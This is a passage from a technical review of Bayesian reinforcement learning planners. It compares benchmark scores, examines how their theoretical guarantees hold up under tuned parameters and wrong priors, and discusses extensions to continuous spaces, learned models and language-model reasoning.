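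Average reward over the test problems is noisy because the environments differ so much. In the two-step example, the lead of 0.008 over playing safe would need about 24,000 test problems to reach two standard errors. Castronovo and colleagues reduce the noise by running all planners on the same sample of problems and comparing them pair by pair.

### OPPS, a search over simple formulas

*Bayes Adaptive Reinforcement Learning versus Off-line Prior-based Policy Search* (Castronovo, Ernst and Fonteneau, 2014) used this kind of test to compare BAMCP with offline prior-based policy search (OPPS), which does nearly all its computation before the agent starts. OPPS builds a list of short formulas that each score every action. The formulas combine action values from three models: the average model, the average model under a uniform prior, and a model that assumes every action leaves the state unchanged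 until the data show otherwise. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

OPPS chooses a formula by treating each one on the list as an arm of a multi-armed bandit. Pulling an arm means drawing an MDP from the prior, running the formula on it once and recording the return. UCB1, a standard bandit rule, decides which formula to try next. It guarantees that OPPS will probably find the best formula on the list if it has enough tries, but nothing guarantees that any formula on the list is good.

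The test problems are random versions of the Chain with three actions and $\gamma=0.95$. In the basic version, each action in each state either advances the agent or returns it to the start, with a probability drawn uniformly. The optimistic version favours advancing by five to one, and the pessimistic version favours returning by the same ratio. In the uniform version, any state can follow any other. Each score is an average over 10,000 problems, and both methods know the distribution the problems are drawn from.

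| Version of the Chain | OPPS | BAMCP, 1 simulation per step | BAMCP, 500 simulations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 42.29 | 31.71 | 34.27 |
| Optimistic | 110.48 | 92.71 | 95.27 |
| Pessimistic | 35.89 | 33.77 | 34.90 |
| Uniform | 57.37 | 47.92 | 50.06 |

OPPS won every time. It needed five to eight hours of preparation and then about 0.04 seconds per step, while BAMCP with 500 simulations took about 3 seconds per step. A BAMCP run of about 240 steps takes 12 minutes, so six hours of preparation takes as long as 30 such runs.

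OPPS averaged 42.29 on the basic version, so the Bayes-optimal value there must be at least about 42. BAMCP converges to that value in the limit, but it scored about 8 less. Going from 10 to 100 simulations raised its score by only 0.76. At that rate, closing the gap would take more than ten further tenfold increases in simulations.

The exploration constant may be responsible. Castronovo and colleagues kept the default settings of Guez and colleagues, which include $c=3$, but the rewards here reach 10, and the condition in the theorem would require a $c$ above 200. The returns in this test have a standard deviation of about 13. Suppose that the first simulation of an action returns 13 less than the best average so far. With $c=3$, UCT won't try that action again until $3\sqrt{\ln n}$ exceeds 13, which takes more than 100 million simulations. Unless the program rescaled the rewards, one unlucky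 simulation could therefore remove the best action from the search. If so, $c$ has to grow with the rewards in practice, as the theorem's condition implies.

According to an erratum to the paper, the program in the first version gave BAMCP the expected reward of each action instead of the reward of each transition. BAMCP scored significantly better with the expected reward, which reveals something about the true transition probabilities.

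### A wider benchmark

The 2016 benchmark by Castronovo and colleagues extended the test to more planners and to random versions of the Chain, Double-loop and 5×5 grid problems. Most of the planners cannot stop on demand, so the researchers ran each one with many parameter settings, without setting time limits in advance, and recorded the time it used before the first step and during the run. They then identified the best planner within any given pair of limits on these two times.

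The table gives each planner's best score when its prior is correct. The scores come from an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The 95 percent margins are at most 1.9 on the Chain, 0.1 on Double-loop and 0.3 on the grid.

| Method | Settings tried | Chain | Double-loop | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 | 31.12 | 2.79 | 0.22 |
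| EXPLOIT, with or without random actions | 11 | 40.62 | 3.05 | 6.90 |
| OPPS | 40 | 42.47 | 3.10 | 7.03 |
| BEB | 10 | 41.72 | 3.09 | 6.76 |
| BAMCP | 21 | 35.56 | 3.11 | 6.43 |
| BFS3 | 72 | 39.84 | 2.90 | 3.46 |
| SBOSS | 77 | 35.90 | 2.81 | 4.50 |

On the Chain and the grid, the best version of EXPLOIT never acted at random, so it was the plain average-model planner from the first section. Its score was within the margin of error of those of BEB and OPPS. Unlike in the two-step example, an agent that only exploits on these tasks still learns something about the path to the reward from every move. The planners' scores differ little on Double-loop, because random actions earn 90 percent of the best score.

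BEB does far better here than in Dearden's maze. Its bonus, as described in the benchmark, differs slightly from the one in the theorem because it divides $\beta$ by the count of the specific transition instead of the total count for the state-action pair. If these counts include the prior's, the difference is harmless. The expected value of $\beta/\phi_{s,a,s'}$ over the next states is $k\beta/n_{s,a}$, where $k$ is the number of possible next states, so the change only multiplies $\beta$ by $k$.

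Time limits change the ranking. OPPS performs poorly with a few seconds of preparation and very well with a minute or more. Without that preparation, SBOSS is the first planner to beat random actions when decisions must be fast, and BEB matches OPPS with moderate time per step. With long decision times, BFS3 catches up on the Chain and BAMCP on Double-loop, but neither does on the grid. Castronovo (2016) argues in the doctoral thesis *Offline Policy-search in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in the field often ignore computation time, although every real application limits it.

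Each score in the table is the best from 10 to 77 settings tried on the test problems, which favors planners with many settings. SBOSS and BFS3 did poorly despite this advantage. The scores also depend on using the correct prior. With a uniform prior, the best score on the grid falls from 7.03 to 1.09.

More recent work has addressed other questions. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, still lists BEETLE, BAMCP, BEB and VBRB among the main approximations. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) compares versions of posterior sampling with Bayesian forms of temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each value estimate towards the next one. It does not include the tree-search and bonus planners above in that comparison.

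### Tested parameters and proven parameters

The experiments rarely test the planners as the theorems describe them. The table compares the parameter value each theorem requires with the value used to get the reported score. For BEB, BOLT and POT, the table assumes $\gamma=0.95$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a horizon of 150, and for POT also $\delta=0.1$ and only ten rounds of replanning. The required value for BOSS was calculated earlier for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

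| Planner and problem | Parameter | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEB, Chain | $\beta$ | 45,000 | 1 |
| BOLT, Chain | $\eta$ | 150 | 7 |
| POT, Chain | $\beta$ | 9,500 | 3.2 |
| BOSS, Chain | $B$ | 560,000 | 10 |
| VBRB, Wumpus | $\beta_P$ | Above 300 | 0.24 |
| BAMCP, maze | $c$ | Above 60 (sufficient, not necessary) | 3 |

The proofs for the first five planners do not apply at the smaller values. BEB at $\beta=1$ is close to EXPLOIT, which is BEB at $\beta=0$, and its good scores show that a little optimism helps. The theorem concerns a planner that is optimistic at every step, so these scores do not test it.

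Tuning also uses knowledge of the environment's dynamics, which a learning agent lacks. Araya-López and colleagues therefore argue that a planner should do well on different problems with the same parameters. By that standard, a planner's best score matters less than how much reward it loses with a poor setting. On the Chain with the full prior, changing the parameter from its best tested value to 150 reduces BOLT's reward by 4 percent and BEB's by 52 percent. This difference does follow from the theory, because BOLT limits its optimism to what probabilities allow and BEB does not.

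The test problems are also small. Apart from the maze, the domains with published score tables have at most 100 physical states, and the Chain has five. Guez and colleagues ran BAMCP on a grid with infinitely many squares, averaging over 50 grids drawn from a prior, but the other planners could not be run on it because BOSS, BEB and posterior sampling have to solve a model of the whole grid, and BFS3 has to compute a new posterior at every node of its search.

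## What is left of the guarantees when the prior is wrong or the problem is large?

In the benchmark by Castronovo and colleagues, scores on the grid fell sharply when the planners had the wrong prior. Most of the theorems do not cover that case, because they assume that the true MDP is drawn from the agent's own prior. Several also require a particular kind of prior.

| Planner | Assumption about the true MDP | Priors the theorem covers |
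|---|---|---|
| R-MAX, MBIE-EB | None | No prior needed |
| BEB, BOLT, POT | Comes from the agent's prior | Independent Dirichlet |
| BOSS, VBRB, BFS3 | Comes from the agent's prior | Any whose posterior becomes accurate after enough observations |
| Posterior sampling | Comes from the agent's prior | Any |
| BOP | None | Independent Dirichlet |
| BAMCP | None | Any from which the agent can sample |

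The theorems for BOP and BAMCP need no assumption about the true MDP because they concern a single planning decision. With enough computation, both planners find the action that is best according to the agent's beliefs, but that action can be bad if the beliefs are wrong.

### Strong priors on the Chain

Kolter and Ng ran BEB on the Chain for 5,000 steps with each of several priors. A weak uniform prior made little difference, but a strong one, worth 25 imaginary observations per state-action pair, reduced BEB's reward. With $\beta=2.5$, the value that worked best in their other runs, the strong prior cuts BEB's initial bonus from 2.5 to 0.096, less than the reward of 0.2 for returning to the first state. It also distorts the model, because the true transitions are far from uniform. After 100 real attempts to advance, 80 of them successful, the agent estimates the success probability at 0.68,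 so it puts the chance of four successes in a row at 21 percent instead of the true 41 percent.

A wrong prior can also reverse the ranking of the planners. In *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, Kawaguchi and Araya-López first gave each planner an almost empty prior and its best parameter setting. Over 1,000 steps on the Chain, POT earned 347.5, BOLT 345.7, BEB 342.3 and VBRB 326.4. The best policy earns about 368. With strong uniform priors, worth up to 100 observations per state-action pair, VBRB did best and POT worst.

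Kawaguchi and Araya-López attribute the reversal to how greedy each planner is, and the bonus sizes support this. Under a uniform prior worth 100 observations, BEB's bonus at its tuned setting is 0.025, while VBRB's is 0.44 because VBRB's bonus shrinks only with the square root of the count. VBRB therefore keeps exploring long enough for the data to outweigh the prior. With a good prior, the same exploration is wasteful. When the prior contained a few observations in the true proportions, POT needed the equivalent of 0.035 observations per pair to earn more than 350, and BOLT needed 0.33.

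### A limit on the cost of a wrong prior

For an exactly Bayes-optimal agent, a short argument limits the loss. Let $\omega$ be the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the agent's prior and the distribution from which nature really draws the MDP. The expected return of a fixed policy is an average over models, so if returns lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, changing the distribution changes this average by at most $\omega V_{\max}$. Let $\pi$ be the policy that is optimal for the agent's prior and $\pi^*$ the one that is optimal for the true distribution. Then

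$$V_{\text{true}}(\pi)\;\ge\;V_{\text{prior}}(\pi)-\omega V_{\max}\;\ge\;V_{\text{prior}}(\pi^*)-\omega V_{\max}\;\ge\;V_{\text{true}}(\pi^*)-2\omega V_{\max}.$$

In the version of the two-step example in which the agent chooses forever with $\gamma=0.9$, suppose that $p$ really is uniform but the agent starts with counts (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), as if it had already seen one failure. It then plays safe forever and earns 5.5. With the correct prior it would have earned at least 5.975, so it loses at least 0.475. The distance $\omega$ is 1/4 and $V_{\max}$ is 10, so the bound allows a loss of 5.

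Approximate planners can lose more. Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2021 that over $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, a wrong prior lowers Thompson sampling's expected total reward by at most on the order of $\omega H^2$, and that no better rate is possible in general. The extra factor of $H$ arises because the agent draws from its posterior at every step. On average over histories, the posteriors under the two priors differ by at most $2\omega$, so each of the $H$ draws has at most that probability of leading to a different action. Each different action can lose up to $H$ in reward.

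Neither bound helps if the true MDP is fixed and the prior is continuous, because $\omega$ is then 1. A bound on the ratio of probabilities is more useful. If nature's distribution never gives any set of models more than $w$ times the probability that the prior gives it, a guarantee that fails with probability $\delta$ under the prior still holds with probability at least $1-w\delta$ under nature's distribution. Suppose that nature draws $p$ uniformly from between 0.85 and 0.95. For a uniform prior on $p$, $w$ is 10, so running BOSS with ten times as many sampled models restores its chance of being optimistic. For a prior with counts (1, 99), $w$ is above $10^{100}$, and no feasible number of samples would help.

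### Planning with a model known to be wrong

A 2014 experiment by Guez and colleagues shows that planning over beliefs can help even when the prior is wrong. The agent sees a sequence of mushrooms from a real data set of 8,124 specimens, each described by 22 attributes such as colour and odour, and chooses to eat or ignore each one. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives −15, and ignoring a mushroom gives 0. About 52 percent of the specimens are edible, so eating a mushroom at random gives −4.6 on average. The expected immediate reward of eating is positive only if the mushroom is edible with a probability above 0.75.

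The agent's prior assumes that mushrooms come in an unknown number of clusters, and that attributes and edibility are independent within each cluster. The real data were not generated this way. BAMCP still earned a positive return with no initial data, at $\gamma=0.97$ over 150 steps, while Thompson sampling with the same prior did worse. Guez and colleagues suspect that Thompson sampling was too optimistic. Each model it draws from the posterior specifies whether the current mushroom is edible, so a Thompson sampling agent that believes the mushroom is edible with probability 0.6 eats it 60 percent of the time, at an average loss of 3. BAMCP weighs that loss against what it could learn about later mushrooms.

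### Priors that link states

A prior that links states can reduce the number of observations an agent needs by orders of magnitude. On the Chain with one shared slip probability, every step is an observation of the same unknown quantity, and BEB's proof still works if the agent keeps one pair of counts for all state-action pairs. With $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the agent stops updating those counts after 4,000 steps, and BEB is always within $\varepsilon$ of Bayes-optimal from then on, so at most 4,000 steps can be worse than that. Under the flat prior, the bound is ten million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

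The savings grow with the number of objects. In Paint/Polish, each can has four binary features, so four cans have $16^4=65{,}536$ joint states. An action applies one operation to one can. Under a flat Dirichlet prior, the agent has to learn the effect of painting the first can separately for every configuration of the other three. The factored prior of Asmuth and Littman has one table of counts for all cans, with 16 states. If there are $a$ operations, the number of distributions to learn falls from $262{,}144a$ to $16a$. The limit on discoveries in the theorem for BFS3 would fall by the same factor of 16,384 if the agent counted observations of the shared distributions. This explains why BFS3 could solve the four-can problem only with the factored prior.

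If one of the cans behaves differently from the others, an agent that shares counts under the factored prior gives the truth probability zero, and no amount of data can change that. An agent with the flat prior learns slowly, but that prior rules nothing out. Asmuth and Littman describe a compromise, a prior that allows clusters of states to share the same dynamics but does not require it. The agent can then discover the structure, or end up with the same estimates as under the flat prior if there is none.

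This flexibility requires more computation. Sampling from a Dirichlet posterior is easy, but sampling from the cluster posterior requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches the right distribution only through a long series of small random changes. With 10,000 simulations of 90 steps, a planner that samples at every transition, as BFS3 does, needs 900,000 samples, while BAMCP needs 10,000 because it samples one model at the root of each simulation.

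Lazy sampling also works when the prior links states. Guez and colleagues drew only the shared parameters at the start of each simulation, which let BAMCP plan on the infinite grid of the previous section. Reward locations there are correlated, so finding one reward changes the agent's beliefs about squares it has not visited. The PAC and regret bounds in the earlier sections contain the number of states $S$, so they are infinite here. BAMCP's convergence argument still applies, because an agent with four moves can reach at most 16,381 squares in 90 steps, which makes the search tree finite. But the argument gives no bound on how many simulations are needed or how many bad steps the agent takes.

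### Covering a continuous space

If states are continuous, as for a robot arm, visit counts are useless because the agent never visits the same state twice. *Bayes-CPACE* (Lee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2018) replaces counts with distances between points, each consisting of a physical state, a belief (one probability per candidate model) and an action. It assumes that the list of candidate models is finite and that the value function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

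Bayes-CPACE learns offline, over many simulated episodes. Nature draws a new model from the list at the start of each episode, and the belief returns to the prior, so during training the assumption that the true MDP comes from the prior holds by construction. The planner stores the points it has tried and what happened there. To estimate the value of a new point $x$, it finds the $k$ nearest stored points $x_j$ and computes

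$$\tilde Q(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\min\Big(\tilde Q(x_j)+2L\,d(x,x_j),\;\tilde Q_{\max}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\tilde Q_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the values. Points far from any stored one get high estimates, so the planner is optimistic about unfamiliar regions, as R-MAX is about unfamiliar pairs. A point is known once its $k$-th nearest neighbour is within $\varepsilon/(2L)$, and the planner stores only points that are not yet known.

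The proof applies the argument about known pairs from Strehl and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy is within $7\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the Bayes-optimal value on all but

$$\frac{2Q_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big(k\,\mathcal N\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2L}\big)+\ln\frac2\delta\Big)\ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, provided that $k$ is at least $(\tilde Q_{\max}/\varepsilon)^2\ln(4\mathcal N/\delta)$ and at most $4\mathcal N/\delta$. The covering number $\mathcal N(r)$ is roughly the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover all the points the agent can reach.

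The covering number grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Each continuous state or action variable adds a dimension, and so does each candidate model after the first. With six state variables, two action variables and two models, the space has nine dimensions, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies $\mathcal N$ by about $2^9=512$.

The constant $L$ matters just as much. Lee and colleagues derive it by assuming that two beliefs never move further apart after the same observation, but this is false in the Tiger problem, one of their own tests. In this problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening correctly identifies the tiger's door with probability 0.85. Suppose one agent believes with probability 0.99 that the tiger is on the left, and another with probability 0.999. If both hear it on the right, their beliefs become 0.946 and 0.994, more than five times as far apart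 as before.

The theorem still holds because it requires only that the value function be smooth. As with the rounding of beliefs, averaging over models makes the value smooth in the belief, and the best achievable value changes by at most $V_{\max}/2$ times the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, this gives $L=10$ for the belief, whereas the paper's formula gives at least 400. The table shows how many beliefs each physical state and action needs to guarantee a value within 1 of the optimum when the largest possible value is 20.

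| Candidate models | Constant from the paper | Constant from the averaging argument |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112,000 | 2,800 |
| 5 | $4\times10^{19}$ | $1.4\times10^{13}$ |

These figures cover every possible belief, but the agent may be able to reach only a few. In the Tiger problem, the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Once that difference reaches five, the belief is so close to certainty that Lee and colleagues let the planner use the exact values of the corresponding model. This leaves nine beliefs, which with three actions make 27 points. Even then, $k$ has to be above 50 million for $\delta=0.1$, because the planner must average out the randomness of the outcomes.

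Bayes-CPACE scored 18.0 on Tiger, about the same as SARSOP, an established offline planner for hidden states, which scored 17.8. In a more revealing version, the agent walks to one of two corners and learns where the tiger is only if it first touches the opposite wall. With continuous positions, Bayes-CPACE made the detour and scored 25.4. QMDP, a simpler method that assumes all uncertainty will vanish after one step, scored 0, because under that assumption the detour has no value. All these tests had discrete actions, and the theorem covers continuous ones only if the planner can find the exact best action at every step.

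### Searching with learned models

The planners so far assume that one of the agent's candidate models is correct. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use recorded data to train several neural networks to predict next states and rewards, each from a different random starting point. The agent's belief gives each network a weight, and the weights start equal. After each transition, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that its network gave to the observed next state and reward, then rescales the weights.

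The networks may all be wrong, particularly for states and actions that are rare in the data. The agent can only give more weight to the least inaccurate network, so the planner also subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the networks' estimates of an action's value differ. The penalty does not protect the agent where all the networks have the same error.

The search, Continuous BAMCP, adds actions and next states to each node gradually. A node visited $N$ times has about $N^\alpha$ actions, with $\alpha$ below 1, and otherwise the simulation reuses existing ones. Reusing next states breaks the root sampling of the original BAMCP, whose proof requires each simulation to draw the next state from its own model. A stored next state may be nearly impossible under that model. Continuous BAMCP therefore updates the belief at every node, which takes little compute when the belief is a short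 list of weights.

Chen and colleagues prove that after $E$ simulations of depth $d$, the error of the root value is at most

$$C_0E^{-\gamma_0}+\gamma^{d}\varepsilon_V,$$

where $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest error of the learned values at the leaves, and $C_0$ and $\gamma_0$ are positive constants. The probability that this bound fails shrinks exponentially as $E$ grows. But the benchmark is the optimal value of the learned model with its penalties, not of the real environment. Convergence can also be extremely slow. The recursion in the proof adds at least 4 to $1/\gamma_0$ for every level of the tree, so $\gamma_0$ is at most $1/(4d)$. At depth five, halving the first term takes at least $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as many simulations.

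The experiments support the Bayesian part of the method more directly than the theorem does. Predictions were more accurate with updated weights than with equal weights on 10 of 12 simulated robot tasks, and the full method had the highest average score on those tasks, 80.3 compared with 76.5 for the next best. In a simulation of a fusion reactor, where scores closer to zero are better, a baseline without belief updates scored −71.0. Adding the updates raised this to −28.0, and adding the search raised it to −20.6. In both settings, the agent ends up choosing actions with a neural network trained on the search results, and the theorem does not cover that network.

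### Learning to update beliefs

VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) also learns the belief update. It trains one network on many tasks to compress each task's history into an approximate posterior, and a second network to choose actions from the state and that posterior. Its guarantee concerns only the training objective. The history-dependent policy with the highest average return over the training tasks is by definition Bayes-optimal for the distribution of those tasks. Training is not guaranteed to find this policy, and the definition implies no PAC or regret bound for VariBAD.

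Even perfect training would not fix a wrong prior, because the prior is now the collection of training tasks. If there are ten kinds of task and the agent trains on 1,000 random draws, the distance $\omega$ between the sample frequencies and the true ones is at most 0.047 on average. By the bound above, the agent then loses on average at most about 9.5 percent of the largest possible value. Reducing this bound to 1 percent takes about 90,000 draws. With a continuous range of tasks, $\omega$ is 1 for any number of draws, so a useful bound would have to assume that similar tasks have similar values.

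A learned belief can also omit information the agent needs. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška et al., 2026) gives an example with two cells that may each hold an object. Under one belief exactly one cell is occupied, and under the other either both are or neither is. Each cell is occupied with probability 1/2 in both cases, so a network given only the mean and spread for each cell cannot distinguish the two beliefs. The same problem affects a planner that is uncertain about transitions. Suppose the agent tries one of two untried actions and gets no reward. If exactly one of the actions gives a reward, it must be the other one. If both do or neither does, the other gives no reward either. VBRB's bonus depends only on the mean and variance for each action, so it is the same in both cases.

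Their planner, BETS, trains a network to represent such dependencies and updates the representation at every node of a search tree. It was among the best planners in all six test problems, while every competitor did much worse in at least one. BETS assumes that the dynamics are known and only the state is hidden, so it would apply to unknown transitions only if the designer treated the transition model as part of the hidden state. The support for BETS is experimental, and the convergence theorems for BAMCP do not apply to it because its beliefs are approximate at every node.

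### Reasoning in language models

*Beyond Markovian* presents BARL, an algorithm that trains a language model to change its approach when its first attempt at a problem looks wrong. BARL treats each candidate answer as the hypothesis that the model is in an MDP that rewards that answer. For every training problem, the candidates are the final answers of five sampled solutions plus the correct answer. BARL scores each reasoning step by its weighted average value over these hypotheses. The weight of a hypothesis is the probability the model currently assigns to its answer, multiplied by a factor that shrinks whenever the rewards predicted by the hypothesis differ from those observed.

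The theoretical case is the binary tree from the first section. According to the proof, the adaptive policy earns 1, while the best Markovian policy, which looks only at the current node, earns $1/2^T$, or about 0.001 for ten levels.

The size of this gap depends on how many attempts each policy gets. The proof adds up the Markovian policy's probabilities of reaching each leaf and sets the total to 1, which is correct only if the policy goes down the tree once. The adaptive policy may go down as many as $2^T$ times. A deterministic Markovian policy gains nothing from more attempts. But a policy that turns left or right at random at each node is also Markovian, and with $2^T$ attempts it finds the reward with probability

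$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{2^T}\Big)^{2^T}\approx 0.63.$$

With unlimited attempts, a random policy takes 1,024 attempts on average to find the reward when there are ten levels, while the adaptive policy takes about 513. The adaptive policy therefore has an exponential advantage over deterministic policies, but is only about twice as fast as random ones.

The example also assumes that the agent sees a reward of zero at a wrong leaf. After training, nobody tells a language model whether its answer is correct, so it has to judge its own attempts. *Beyond Markovian* trains the model to infer from its own text what the rewards would have been. The theorem does not cover how well the model does this, or whether BARL's training finds the adaptive policy.

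In tests on mathematics problems with three models, BARL's average accuracy was 60.3, 65.1 and 59.3 percent, compared with 59.6, 64.5 and 58.9 percent for the better of two methods without a posterior. BARL's leads were 0.4 to 0.7 points, and the standard deviations across training runs were 0.1 to 0.4. BARL had a larger advantage in length, using up to 39 percent fewer tokens than one of those methods and 50 percent fewer than the other. An earlier attempt to represent the posterior with several value estimates failed to capture the model's uncertainty, probably because the estimates shared most of their parameters.
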